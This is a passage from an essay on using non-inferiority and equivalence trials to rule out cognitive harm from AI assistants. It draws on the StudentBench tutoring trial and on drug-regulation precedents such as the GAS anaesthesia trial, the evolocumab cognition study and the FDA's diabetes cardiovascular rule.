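Evidence that an effect is exactly zero also differs from evidence that it is too small to matter. Patra and Jha imagine a trial of a reading app with 10,000 pupils in each group, in which the app's users score 0.03 SD higher. The gain is statistically significant, with an interval from about 0.002 to 0.058 SD, yet with a prior spread of 0.5 SD, the Bayes factor favours exactly zero by nearly 4 to 1. A school deciding whether to buy the app can ignore this disagreement, because every value in the interval is far below the 0.2 SD that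 the school district in the example had decided would justify the cost. Similarly, a very large trial of an AI assistant might find a statistically significant loss that is too small to matter. Users need any loss to be small, not exactly zero, and statisticians have formal tests for showing that it is smaller than a chosen amount.

### What a null result contributes

An interval that includes zero can still rule out large harms. In the fraction trial, it excludes losses much above 0.31 SD, so this assistant probably doesn't cause losses as large as the 0.42 SD that Liu and colleagues found for reading or the 0.74 SD that Shen and Tamkin found among programmers, at least when used briefly for this task.

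A null result can also go into a pooled analysis. If the trial by Maier and colleagues and the better fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues measured the same effect, combining them, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a loss of about 0.16 SD, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.29. This loss is smaller than the one Liu and colleagues reported, and the estimate is slightly more precise, whereas a count of verdicts would show only that one study found harm and one didn't. Whether to combine them is debatable, since one assistant gave answers more readily than the other, and the combined figure may not be right for either.

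Studies can be pooled only if researchers publish enough detail. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, a separate paper on programming, excluded 25 reports found in their database search because the statistics were insufficient. When a study was otherwise suitable, they wrote to its authors, but nobody supplied what they needed. A paper that says only "no significant difference" can't be pooled for the same reason.

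Their analysis of learning covered ten studies with 1,069 participants. In seven of the ten, students took the exam without AI, and those who had learned with AI scored 0.06 SD lower on average, with an interval from a loss of 0.36 to a gain of 0.24. So even a pooled null result can fail to rule out a loss of 0.20 SD. The average may also hide variation, because the studies' results differed by much more than chance would explain. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true effect in unaided exams varies between settings with an SD of about 0.37. If so, about a third of settings would have a loss greater than 0.2 SD, and about a quarter would have a gain greater than 0.2 SD. Ten studies give only a crude estimate of this spread, and six of them were not fully randomised, so some of the variation may come from weak designs rather than from AI.

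A null result can sometimes justify saying that something makes no practical difference. Martin Burton, writing for Cochrane UK, part of an organisation that reviews medical evidence, explains that this requires a large body of evidence, with large numbers of patients, that shows no detectable difference under the appropriate statistical tests. Reviewers can then conclude that any effect is trivially small and that further studies are unnecessary. The studies of programming students are far from meeting this standard, with an interval 0.6 SD wide.

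## How can a trial be designed to rule out harm?

A non-inferiority trial can provide evidence of safety because the researchers start by assuming that the assistant causes an unacceptable loss, and they may call the assistant acceptable only if the data contradict that assumption. An ordinary trial instead tests the assumption that the assistant makes no difference. Before a non-inferiority trial starts, the researchers have to fix the margin, which is the largest loss that would still count as acceptable.

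Drug companies use non-inferiority trials when an effective treatment already exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical. *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance for industry from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes the case of reteplase, a new drug for dissolving blood clots after a heart attack. The established drug was streptokinase, which earlier trials had shown to lower the death rate by about 2.6 percentage points, and by at least 2.1 after allowing for uncertainty. Reviewers decided that a new drug could lose no more than half of that lower figure, so the company had to rule out a death rate more than 1.05 points higher with reteplase than with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved the drug.

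### The reversed hypotheses

For an AI assistant, let L be the true loss, meaning the average unassisted performance of people who went without the assistant minus that of people who used it. Let M be the margin. The hypotheses are:

- Null hypothesis: L ≥ M (the loss is at least as large as the margin)
- Alternative hypothesis: L < M (any loss is smaller than the margin)

Suppose the researchers with 200 office workers had set a margin of 2 marks out of 100, or 0.2 SD. (The right size for a margin is a separate question, and this one is only for illustration.) They would measure how far the estimated loss falls below the margin, in standard errors:

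z = (M − estimated loss) / standard error

If z is more than 1.96, the researchers reject the null hypothesis. An assistant whose true loss was exactly 2 marks would pass this test only 2.5% of the time, and a more harmful one less often. Equivalently, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the loss must lie below the 2-mark margin.

The office workers' trial failed. The estimated loss was 2 marks, so z was zero, and the interval extended to a loss of 4.8 marks. The trial would have failed even if the two groups had scored the same on average, because the interval would then have extended to a loss of 2.8 marks. Suppose the researchers had instead recruited 1,000 workers for each group and found a loss of 0.3 marks. The standard error would be about 0.45 marks, z would be 3.8, and the interval would extend to a loss of 1.2 marks, so the assistant would pass.

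A very small non-inferiority trial will probably fail to rule out harm, whereas a conventional trial of the same size can end in a reassuring "no significant difference". A developer who wants to pass therefore has a reason to recruit more people.

### Possible verdicts

The conclusion depends on where the interval lies relative to zero and to the margin. The table shows five invented results for the office workers, still with a margin of 2 marks. Negative numbers mean that people who had used the assistant did better.

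| Workers in each group | Estimated loss (marks) | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3 | −0.6 to 1.2 | Safe within the margin |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Detectable loss, but smaller than the margin |
| 100 | 2.0 | −0.8 to 4.8 | Inconclusive |
| 400 | 2.0 | 0.6 to 3.4 | Harmful, but the loss may be smaller or larger than the margin |
| 400 | 4.0 | 2.6 to 5.4 | Harmful, with a loss larger than the margin |

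In the second row, the assistant makes people worse and also passes. Schumi and Wittes (2011) point out in *Through the looking glass*, a guide to these trials, that a treatment can be both "non-inferior" and "inferior", because the opposite of "non-inferior" is only "not shown to be non-inferior". An honest report of such a trial would give both findings so that readers could decide whether they agree with the margin.

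Some experiments on AI assistants can be sorted the same way, using a margin of 0.2 SD. The trial of fraction practice by Maier and colleagues is inconclusive because its interval reached a loss of 0.31 SD. The second fraction experiment by Liu and colleagues belongs in the fourth row. GPT Tutor, the Turkish chatbot that withheld answers, would pass.

This sorting isn't enough to certify GPT Tutor, because I could have chosen a different margin after seeing the results. With a margin of 0.32 SD, the trial by Maier and colleagues would pass too. The draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, strongly discourages setting or changing a margin afterwards. It also says that researchers can rarely justify turning an ordinary trial into a non-inferiority trial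 once it has started, since they may be trying to rescue a failed study.

### Equivalence and the two one-sided tests

In an equivalence trial, the researchers try to show that two groups differ by less than the margin in either direction. The null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least M, whichever group is ahead. The usual method, known as the two one-sided tests procedure, splits this into two null hypotheses:

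- L ≥ M (the assistant's users are worse by at least the margin)
- L ≤ −M (the assistant's users are better by at least the margin)

The researchers test each hypothesis separately and claim equivalence only if they reject both. In the office workers' trial with 1,000 people in each group, the estimated loss of 0.3 marks is 3.8 standard errors from a loss of 2 marks and 5.1 standard errors from a gain of 2 marks, so they would reject both.

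The two tests in an equivalence trial don't have to be made stricter, although researchers who run several tests normally do this because each extra test adds another chance of a false positive. Knopov and Shvai (2026) explain why in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*. Researchers claim equivalence only if both tests succeed, and if that claim is false, at least one of the tests has given a false positive. So if each test gives a false positive at most 5% of the time, the trial will falsely show equivalence at most 5% of the time.

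Many researchers use a 90% interval to test for equivalence. It leaves 5% at each end, so checking that it lies inside the margins gives the same answer as two one-sided tests at the 5% level. Drug researchers use this rule to test whether a generic drug matches the original. The chance of falsely claiming equivalence is still at most 5%, though a 90% interval can look like a lower standard to readers used to 95% intervals.

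The EMA's draft guideline calls for a 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. This halves the permitted rate of false claims, from 1 in 20 with a 90% interval to 1 in 40. The FDA uses the same 2.5% for non-inferiority. The figure comes from ordinary drug trials, in which requiring a 95% interval to exclude zero gives a 2.5% chance of declaring a useless drug better than a placebo. Either interval is mathematically valid, and researchers should say which they are using before they see any data. For an AI assistant, I think the 95% interval is better, because the developer usually wants the trial to succeed and a false claim could affect a very large number of users.

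### Why the question is one-sided

An assistant can fail an equivalence trial by improving cognition as well as by degrading it, but a trial meant to rule out harm only needs to rule out the decline. In the Middlebury trial, students with access to AI scored 0.27 SD higher a week later, when tested without it. If that were the true effect, the assistant would fail an equivalence trial with a margin of 0.2 SD even though it had improved scores.

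A non-inferiority trial sets no upper limit on how well the assistant's users may do, so researchers can also test whether the assistant is beneficial. Schumi and Wittes explain that this second test carries no statistical penalty if it follows the non-inferiority test, since both use the same confidence interval. An interval that lies wholly on the side of a gain shows that the assistant helped, and it has already passed the test for harm.

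Testing for equivalence makes sense when the claim is that two things are interchangeable. For example, a school that wants to replace human tutors with AI tutors might want to know whether students would learn about the same amount, though it presumably would not object if they learned more.

### What drug regulators say about safety

Most non-inferiority trials of drugs concern effectiveness, and the FDA's guidance explicitly leaves out safety. The EMA's draft lists "non-inferior safety" as an objective, which means showing that a treatment does not increase the risk of a side effect by an unacceptable amount compared with another drug, a placebo or no treatment. A trial that compares an assistant's users with people who go without one is closest to a non-inferior safety trial.

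The EMA's guideline still appears to be a draft. The EMA consulted on it from November 2025 to 31 May 2026, and in August 2026 its website listed the *Draft guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* as "Draft: consultation closed". The FDA's guidance is final but does not bind companies.

Prescrire, a French journal that reviews medicines, objected to such safety trials while the EMA was planning the guideline. It argued that every drug has adverse effects, some of which are rare or appear only after long use, so nobody should conclude from a placebo-controlled trial that a drug has none. It asked the EMA to forbid placebo as a comparator in non-inferiority trials.

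A non-inferiority trial supports a claim about one particular harm at one particular time, not the broader claim that a drug has no adverse effects. Delayed harm is a greater concern for AI assistants than for drugs, because an assistant that weakens a skill over years could pass a trial lasting weeks, even if every step in the statistics were correct.

### Trials that could not have found harm

If the groups in a trial have similar results, the assistant may be harmless, or the trial may have been unable to detect harm. Assay sensitivity is a trial's ability to detect a difference if there is one. FDA regulations have required companies to address this since 1985. If a trial is meant to show that two drugs are similar, the company's report must assess whether the trial could have detected a difference, because two drugs can also have similar results when neither works.

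The problem is worse in a non-inferiority trial because careless work can produce the result the sponsor wanted, even if nobody acts in bad faith. Losing track of many participants, using a poor test and not checking whether people followed instructions all tend to make the groups look alike. In an ordinary trial to look for harm, researchers who made these mistakes would probably miss a real harm and have nothing to report. Schumi and Wittes write that non-inferiority trials "tend to reward the careless", and the FDA warns that researchers usually can't correct for poor quality afterwards.

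Schumi and Wittes describe an extreme case in which randomisation goes so wrong that half the people in each group receive the new treatment and half receive the old one. Both groups then contain the same mixture, so their results will be close however different the treatments are. A trial of an AI assistant could end up in this position even with correct randomisation, if half of the people assigned to use the assistant ignored it and half of those assigned to go without used a similar one on their phones.

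A noisy test can have a similar effect when researchers express the margin in standard deviations. Suppose that an assistant lowers people's reasoning ability by 0.3 SD and that the margin is 0.25 SD. With a perfectly reliable test, the assistant should fail. But if half of the variation in scores comes from things like lucky guesses and bad nights' sleep, scores are more spread out than ability is, and the same loss is only 0.3 × √0.5, or about 0.21 SD of the observed scores. The assistant would then pass a large enough trial, even though the loss in ability exceeds the margin.

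Drug companies often cite past trials as evidence of assay sensitivity. If streptokinase beat a placebo in trial after trial, it probably worked in the new trial too, provided the patients, doses and other treatments were similar. The EMA and the FDA call this the constancy assumption. It's unsafe when a treatment's past results are inconsistent. The FDA's examples are drugs for depression, anxiety and pain, which often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials. Doctors may therefore learn very little from a trial that finds a new antidepressant similar to an old one.

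Research on AI assistants has the same difficulty. Plain chatbots caused clear losses in some experiments and no clear loss, or even a gain, in others, and the models change every few months. So researchers can't infer from past experiments that their own trial would have detected harm, and need evidence of this from the trial itself.

### Adding a group that should get worse

A positive control is an extra trial group given something known to cause harm, to show that the trial can detect harm. Drug companies already use one when they test whether a new drug disturbs the heart's rhythm. Some drugs lengthen the QT interval, which is roughly the time the heart's main chambers take to contract and recover, and this can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which sets common standards for drug regulators, recommends a positive control for these studies.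 Its *E14 Questions and Answers* (2012) makes assay sensitivity, the ability to detect such an effect, a condition for accepting a negative result.

*TQT Study Assay Sensitivity*, an article in the trade magazine Applied Clinical Trials, describes the usual practice. One group takes moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that reliably lengthens the QT interval by about 10 milliseconds or more. A negative result for the new drug is believable only if the study detects moxifloxacin's effect.

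For an AI assistant, the obvious positive control is an assistant that hands over complete answers. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of three groups: no assistant, the assistant under test, or the answer-giving assistant. At the end, everyone would do the same tasks alone. The researchers would then make two comparisons:

1. They compare the answer-giving assistant with no assistant. If they can't detect a loss, the trial has not shown that it can find harm, and they stop there.
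2. If they do detect a loss, they compare the assistant under test with no assistant, and check whether the upper end of the interval for its loss is below the margin.

The Turkish mathematics experiment had this structure, although Bastani and colleagues did not set it up as a non-inferiority trial. Their plain chatbot, GPT Base, lowered exam marks by 0.19 SD, so the exam could evidently detect a loss of that size. This makes the result for GPT Tutor more convincing than it would have been with only GPT Tutor and a control group.

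A positive control has to do about as much harm as the researchers want to rule out. The heart studies are supposed to be able to detect a change of about 5 milliseconds, and moxifloxacin's effect is at least twice that, so it is slightly easier to detect. Detecting a loss of 0.4 SD from an answer-giving assistant likewise doesn't show that a trial could detect a loss of 0.1 SD. The researchers should also check that the positive control causes about as large a loss as it did in earlier trials. If the loss is much smaller, something in the trial may be shrinking differences, including any caused by the assistant under test.

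The positive control may also fail to cause harm if most people never ask it for a complete answer, as happened with the ordinary assistant in the trial by Maier and colleagues. Researchers could avoid this by having the control assistant display the full solution to every problem without being asked. Even then, if it causes a loss of 0.2 SD and each group has 400 people, researchers will by chance fail to find a significant loss in about one trial in five, and will have to discard a result that might have been correct.

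Giving people something because it is likely to harm them raises an ethical objection. In a related case, the EMA accepts giving patients a placebo although an effective drug exists, but only for a limited time, if the delay causes no serious or irreversible harm and patients can switch to the real treatment later. By that standard, it is easy to defend letting adults copy fraction answers for ten minutes, but hard to defend giving schoolchildren a tool that supplies answers for a year, unless perhaps they already use one and the trial changes nothing for them.

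The larger difficulty is that no assistant is known to cause a lasting loss of memory, attention or reasoning. A positive control that lowers marks on today's fraction test shows that the trial can detect poor learning of fractions, but not that it could detect a slow decline in attention. Researchers could use a different cause of harm, such as a night without sleep, to show that their attention test works. This wouldn't show that the trial was long enough for an assistant to affect anyone's attention.

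### StudentBench

*StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the few large trials of AI that used equivalence testing. The researchers work at Handshake AI, part of a company that connects students with employers. Their 2,383 participants, most of them aged 18 to 24, took a practice version of the GRE, an American entrance exam for graduate school, in mathematics ("quantitative") or English ("verbal"). A few took both. They spent about five minutes reviewing their mistakes, had an hour of AI tutoring, human tutoring or no tutoring, and then took a second test with new questions.

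The AI group had 2,139 sessions, compared with 140 for human tutors and 190 for no tutoring. The AI tutors were general-purpose language models with short instructions to teach, and the researchers pooled the results of 13 of them in each section. The human tutors were experts who taught one student at a time by video call. Students with no tutor spent the hour watching videos unrelated to the GRE.

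The researchers set equivalence bounds of ±0.25 SD and used a 90% interval. They used the SD of students' gains between the two tests, about 16 percentage points, so the bounds were ±4.09 points, or just over one question out of 27. Scores on the first test varied more than gains did, so the same bounds are about ±0.2 SD of first-test scores.

| Section | AI minus human (points) | 90% interval | Bounds | p-value | Equivalent at 5%? | Equivalent at 2.5%? |
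|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both combined | −0.58 | −2.18 to 1.03 | ±4.09 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| Quantitative | +0.88 | −1.80 to 3.56 | ±4.14 | 0.028 | Yes | No |
| Verbal | −2.19 | −4.31 to −0.07 | ±3.89 | 0.085 | No | No |

The p-value here is the larger of the two from the one-sided tests, so a small value is evidence of equivalence. For both sections combined, students with AI tutors gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors, and the interval lies well inside the bounds. The quantitative section passes under the 90% rule that Northcutt and colleagues used but would fail under the EMA's 95% rule, so the choice of interval can change the result. The verbal section fails under both. Its interval extends past the lower bound and excludes zero, so the AI tutors were probably worse than the human ones for verbal questions, by an amount that may or may not exceed the margin.

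The group without tutoring makes the result easier to interpret. These students gained 7.8 points, more than half the gain with AI tutors, presumably from reviewing their mistakes and having seen this kind of test before. If the trial had included only AI and human tutors, their similar results might have meant that neither taught anything. Compared with no tutoring, AI tutoring added 6.15 points (95% interval 4.08 to 8.21) and human tutoring added 7.04 (3.88 to 10.20). The trial could evidently detect the effect of tutoring, which is evidence of assay sensitivity.

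These figures also show that the bounds were generous. The FDA advises that a margin should never exceed the whole benefit of the established treatment, estimated by the lower end of its confidence interval. For human tutors that is 3.88 points, slightly less than the bound of 4.09. A tutor that was worse than a human by just under the bound might therefore have been no better than watching unrelated videos. The AI tutors did much better than this, but readers can tell only from the comparison with no tutoring, not from the finding of equivalence.

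The 140 sessions with human tutors also provide less independent evidence than their number suggests, because there were only nine human tutors in each section and students who share a tutor tend to get similar results. Northcutt and colleagues adjusted for this. In another check, using a simpler model without students' starting scores, they could not establish equivalence in either section alone. The combined result still held when they excluded each human tutor in turn, and when they excluded the students who had taken both sections.

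Pooling 13 AI tutors measures the average of the mixture, not the effect of any one product. The researchers also compared each of 12 tutors with the human tutors, and six passed. The cheapest of the six, Google's Gemma 4 31B, only just passed. Its interval ran from −3.93 to 1.75 points against a bound of 4.09, and it would have failed at the 2.5% significance level. The researchers did not adjust for running 12 tests, which raises the chance that an inferior tutor passes by luck.

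StudentBench is good evidence that, at least for GRE mathematics, an hour with an AI tutor teaches people roughly as much as an hour with a human tutor. It provides little evidence about whether AI assistants degrade cognition. Students took the second test straight after the tutoring, so nobody knows how much they remembered a month later. The tutors had instructions to teach rather than give answers, whereas people who use an assistant at work often want the answer. An hour is also far too short for a skill to decay through lack of practice, or for anyone to form a habit of giving up on hard problems.

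The comparison group also matters. An hour of AI tutoring was better than an hour of irrelevant videos, but a student without AI would more likely have spent the hour on practice problems. Northcutt and colleagues acknowledge that they had no group that did this. An AI tutor could be better than the videos and still leave students worse off than practising alone, which is the kind of loss that people worry about.

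Northcutt and colleagues hope that others will study how much students retain after AI tutoring. They say they didn't do so themselves because tracking a large sample for months is expensive, and because AI models improve so quickly that the tutors in a long study may be out of date before the results appear.

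## Has anything ever been shown not to harm cognition?

Medical researchers have tracked patients for years to find out whether a treatment harms cognition. In at least two cases, a general anaesthetic for infants and a cholesterol-lowering drug, they set a margin in advance, tested patients' cognition, and ruled out a loss larger than that margin. The FDA has also made companies rule out a different harm, heart attacks and strokes, for a whole class of diabetes drugs. That rule shows what happens when a regulator demands this kind of evidence for every new product.

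### A general anaesthetic for infants

Most general anaesthetics kill nerve cells in young laboratory animals, and some of the animals later learn and remember poorly. About one in ten children in developed countries has a general anaesthetic before the age of three. Studies comparing these children with others had given conflicting results, which were hard to interpret because children have anaesthetics for medical reasons that may themselves affect development. In 2016 the FDA warned that repeated or lengthy anaesthesia in children under three may affect their brains. According to *Perioperative management of infant inguinal hernia surgery*, a 2023 review, the warning rested largely on animal studies.

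The GAS trial was possible because surgeons can repair an infant's groin hernia either under general anaesthetic or with the infant awake and the lower body numbed by an injection near the spine. The injection does not damage nerve cells in animals. Between 2007 and 2013, researchers at 28 hospitals in seven countries randomly assigned 722 infants to one method or the other. The general anaesthetic group breathed a gas called sevoflurane for a median of 54 minutes. When the children were five, psychologists who did not know which group each child was in gave them IQ tests. The trial tested for equivalence, with a margin of 5 IQ points (0.33 SD) in either direction.

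McCann, de Graaff and colleagues (2019), in *Neurodevelopmental outcome at 5 years of age*, reported average IQs of 99.0 after the general anaesthetic and 99.1 after the injection. After adjustment for the children's country and how prematurely they were born, those given the general anaesthetic scored 0.23 points lower, with a 95% interval from 3.06 points lower to 2.59 points higher. The interval lies well inside the margin. Testing this exposure of less than an hour took 12 years, from the first infant in February 2007 to publication in February 2019.

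The result depended on the margin. Against a margin of 0.2 SD, or 3 IQ points, the main analysis would have narrowly failed.

In the group assigned to stay awake, 69 infants had a general anaesthetic anyway, usually because the injection had not worked well enough. Counting them as unexposed would make the groups look more alike and so favour a finding of equivalence. The researchers therefore based their main analysis on the children who had received their assigned treatment, which is called a per-protocol analysis. But this removes children almost entirely from one group, and infants for whom the injection fails may differ from the rest. The researchers also ran an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in their assigned group. It gave a loss of 0.16 points, with an interval from a loss of 2.78 to a gain of 2.45. The two analyses have different weaknesses, so their agreement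 is reassuring.

Researchers studying an AI assistant would find this harder. The anaesthetists knew which 69 infants had received the gas, and for how long. Someone assigned to go without an assistant can open one on a phone, and the researchers may never find out.

The researchers also lost touch with about a quarter of the families, after planning for 10% to drop out. Only 493 of the 719 children in the intention-to-treat analysis had a complete IQ score. Children who had done badly on a test at age two were more likely to be missing at five. The researchers estimated the missing scores from the earlier test and other information about each child.

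The missing data probably did not change the conclusion. By a rough calculation, the untested children in the general anaesthetic group would have had to score about 7 IQ points below the untested children in the other group for the interval to reach the margin. The researchers found that drop-out followed a similar pattern in both groups, which makes such a gap unlikely. The same drop-out rate would be more worrying in a trial of an AI assistant if people who had come to depend on it were less willing to return for a test without it.

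Parents' ratings were less reassuring than the IQ scores. On a questionnaire about their child's planning and self-control, scaled to have an SD of 10, the general anaesthetic group scored 2.7 points worse in the main analysis (interval 0.1 to 5.2). The paper's text says that no interval for a parent's rating excluded zero, but its own table includes this one. The difference may be due to chance, since the researchers compared the groups on more than 25 measures, or to bias, since parents could find out which anaesthetic their child had received. However, *General anesthesia in children and long-term neurodevelopmental deficits*, a systematic review, describes a 2020 analysis that pooled GAS with observational studies and found the same pattern. Children who had had one general anaesthetic were as intelligent as others but had more behavioural problems.

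GAS also did not test repeated or lengthy exposure, which worried the FDA most. No child in the trial had more than two hours of anaesthesia during the hernia operation, and over 80% were boys, because groin hernias are more common in boys. In an observational study that McCann and colleagues cite, children who had one anaesthetic did as well on tests as children who had none, but those who had several were at higher risk of slow processing and poor fine motor skills. People normally use AI assistants repeatedly, whereas a trial like GAS would be closer to giving them one session and testing them five years later.

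### A cholesterol drug

Evolocumab is an injected drug that can lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, to levels far below normal. In early trials of this class of drugs, slightly more patients on the drug than on the comparison treatment reported problems such as poor memory, but fewer than 1% reported any, so the difference was uncertain. In 2014, the FDA required companies to evaluate cognition in at least some of the patients in their large heart trials, according to *PCSK9 inhibition*, a review of these drugs.

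Amgen, which makes evolocumab, was already running a trial of 27,564 patients with diseased arteries. Its cognitive study, EBBINGHAUS, enrolled 1,974 of them. *Cognitive Function in a Randomized Trial of Evolocumab* (Giugliano, Mach and colleagues, 2017) based its main analysis on the 1,204 who had taken a set of touchscreen tests on or before the day of their first dose. Amgen paid for the study and helped design it, and an academic group analysed the data independently.

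The endpoint came from a game in which patients search for tokens hidden in boxes. An efficient player starts each search from the same box. The score, which runs from 4 to 28, counts how often the player starts from a different box, so lower is better. Psychologists use it as a measure of executive function, the ability to plan and organise. The researchers set a margin of 20% of a standard deviation, which came to 0.19 on their standardised scale. No accepted threshold for harm existed, but they noted that the margin was close to the decline expected from six years of normal ageing.

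Over a median of 19 months, scores improved by 0.21 points with evolocumab and 0.29 with a placebo. The upper end of the 95% interval for the loss was less than halfway to the margin, so the study ruled out a loss of more than about 0.1 SD. EBBINGHAUS was roughly twice as precise as GAS, partly because it had more people and partly because the researchers could adjust for each patient's score before treatment and average several later tests. GAS had no earlier scores to adjust for, since newborns can't take an IQ test. Researchers studying an AI assistant could also test people before they start using it.

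Giugliano and colleagues set a margin for only one score. They also compared reaction speed and two kinds of memory and found no significant differences, but set no margins for these. Reaction times slowed by 5.2 milliseconds with evolocumab and 0.9 with the placebo. The difference just missed statistical significance and would be too small for a patient to notice. Eleven patients on evolocumab and eight on the placebo reported cognitive problems such as poor concentration, too few to show much either way. The study also excluded anyone with dementia or mild cognitive impairment, who might be more vulnerable.

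EBBINGHAUS had two advantages that a trial of an AI assistant would lack. The first was a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting evolocumab, so hopes and fears about the drug should have affected both groups equally. People know whether they have an AI assistant, and if researchers gave the control group a useless one, its users would soon notice.

The other advantage was a measurable dose. Patients injected either 140 milligrams every two weeks or 420 every month, and blood tests showed how far their cholesterol had fallen. The researchers could therefore check whether patients with the lowest cholesterol had the worst scores. They found no such pattern, even among the 661 patients on evolocumab whose LDL had fallen below 25 milligrams per decilitre. Researchers can count the hours someone spends with an AI assistant, but an hour of asking for explanations may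 affect a person quite differently from an hour of copying answers.

Nineteen months is short for a drug that people may take for decades. In an extension of Amgen's trial, 473 of the 1,974 patients took cognitive tests for a median of 5.1 more years. Everyone in the extension received evolocumab and knew it. *Long-Term Cognitive Safety of Achieving Very Low LDL Cholesterol with Evolocumab* (2024) reports that the executive function score barely changed, worsening by 0.1 points among patients who had taken the drug from the start and improving by 0.1 among those who had switched from the placebo.

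These results are weaker evidence than they look, because there was no untreated group, so nobody knows what the scores would have been without the drug. Ageing should have worsened them, and practice at the game may have improved them. The only randomised comparison left is between patients who started the drug early and those who started later, whose final scores were 17.5 and 17.3. If the two groups were of similar size, the difference is uncertain by about 0.18 SD in either direction, so the extension could not rule out a loss of 0.19 SD even from the extra months of treatment. Three quarters of the original patients did not take part in the extension, and those who felt worse on the drug may have been less willing to continue.

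A long trial of an AI assistant would face the same problem once the control group was free to use one. People might agree to go without one for three months, but few would agree to seven years.

The 19-month result has some independent support. *PCSK9 Monoclonal Antibodies*, a 2022 review, describes a randomised trial of alirocumab, a similar drug, in which 2,086 patients played the same game over 96 weeks. Researchers again found no effect on cognition. The combined evidence is good for this class of drugs, on this score, over about two years of use.

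### Diabetes drugs and the heart

Before 2008, companies could win approval for a diabetes drug by showing that it lowered blood sugar. Their trials were mostly short and left out many of the patients most likely to have heart attacks. In 2007 two researchers pooled 42 trials of rosiglitazone, a widely used diabetes drug, and estimated that it raised the risk of a heart attack by 43%. The FDA's guidance *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) then asked companies to show that each new drug for type 2 diabetes did not raise cardiovascular risk by an unacceptable amount. This applied even to drugs that had shown no sign of harm.

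The guidance set two limits on the risk ratio, which is the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it. Before approval, the upper end of the ratio's 95% confidence interval had to be below 1.8, which rules out an 80% increase in risk. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, the company could sell the drug but generally had to run another trial to show that the upper end was below 1.3, which rules out a 30% increase. The FDA added that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the interval stayed below 1.8.

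These limits determined how many heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths a trial had to record. The figures below come from *Introductory Remarks*, a set of FDA slides by Chong, Yanoff and colleagues (2018). They are calculated for a drug that has no effect on risk, a trial designed to have a 90% chance of success, and patients of whom 3% have such an event each year. A patient-year is one patient followed for one year.

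| Increase in risk to rule out | Events needed | Patient-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88 | 2,933 |
| 80% | 122 | 4,067 |
| 50% | 256 | 8,533 |
| 30% | 611 | 20,367 |
| 10% | 4,627 | 154,233 |

The numbers follow a simple formula, where R is the risk ratio to rule out and ln is the natural logarithm:

events ≈ 42 / (ln R)²

Because of the square, ruling out a 10% increase takes more than seven times as many events as ruling out a 30% increase.

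By October 2018, eight trials run under the guidance had reported results, with more than 72,000 patients between them. Others were under way. *New Antihyperglycemic Drugs and Heart Failure*, a 2017 review, puts the number of patients enrolled in such trials since 2008 at over 160,000, and a speaker at the FDA's 2018 meeting counted 26 trials. None of the eight found an increase in the events that the companies had to count, and some found a decrease. The company testing semaglutide needed only to rule out an 80% increase before approval, but its trial found 26% fewer events than with a placebo.

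The trials also found harms they were not designed to look for. In SAVOR, a trial of the drug saxagliptin, 16,492 patients took either the drug or a placebo for a median of about two years. In each group, 7.4% had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease, a risk ratio of 1.00 with an interval from 0.89 to 1.12, so saxagliptin easily met the FDA's limit. But 289 patients on the drug went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 228 on the placebo, a 27% increase with an interval from 7% to 51%. Heart failure did not count towards the limit. If the FDA had applied the same limit to heart failure alone, saxagliptin would have failed.

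The company's earlier trials could hardly have revealed this, because they had recorded only 40 cardiovascular events in total, compared with 1,222 in SAVOR, according to the FDA's background document for the 2018 meeting. Other trials found more amputations with canagliflozin and more eye damage with semaglutide, neither of which had shown up in earlier testing.

An AI assistant could likewise leave intact the ability that researchers chose to measure and damage another. Researchers might also be less likely to notice this damage than heart failure. A patient with heart failure goes to hospital, which keeps a record even if the trial isn't about heart failure. Someone whose attention has become slightly worse usually doesn't see a doctor, so a trial will miss the loss unless it includes a test of attention.

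In October 2018 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether companies should still have to rule out cardiovascular harm for every new diabetes drug, even without a warning sign. They voted 10 to 9 to keep the requirement. *Summary Minutes of the Endocrinologic and Metabolic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2019) records that most wanted to drop the two-step limits, and many supported a single limit, such as 1.5, before approval. Some worried that the results might not apply to other patients, because the trials had concentrated on those at high risk.

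The FDA withdrew the rule in March 2020. Its replacement, the draft guidance *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), notes that none of the trials had identified an increased risk of heart attacks and similar events. It asks for at least 4,000 patient-years of experience with a new drug, including 1,500 patients treated for at least a year and 500 for at least two. It also sets minimum numbers for older patients and those with heart or kidney disease. Companies may still have to rule out a particular harm if their early trials raise concerns. By the FDA's figures, 4,000 patient-years is about a fifth of what it takes to rule out a 30% increase in cardiovascular risk.

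The FDA could relax the requirement because it had ten years of results from several types of diabetes drug. No comparable record exists for AI assistants, and one would be harder to build. Saxagliptin stayed the same throughout SAVOR, but a developer may replace the model behind an assistant several times during a two-year trial. Most of the FDA's advisers were reluctant to apply one drug's results even to other drugs of the same type, because nobody knew why some of them protected the heart.

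## How small a loss must be ruled out?

The GAS researchers were prepared to accept a loss of up to 5 IQ points (0.33 SD), and the EBBINGHAUS researchers a loss of about 0.2 SD. Such a margin is a judgement about how much harm people should put up with. Halving it roughly quadruples the number of participants a trial needs. Willems, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?*, suggest that "acceptable-inferiority trials" would be a more honest name for non-inferiority trials, and ask who is supposed to find the inferiority acceptable.

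A drug company can use the proven benefit of an older drug to set an upper limit on the margin, as with reteplase, but a trial that compares an assistant with no assistant has no such limit. In its draft guideline, the EMA asks for a clinical justification of the margin in safety comparisons of this kind, such as an acceptable increase in risk.

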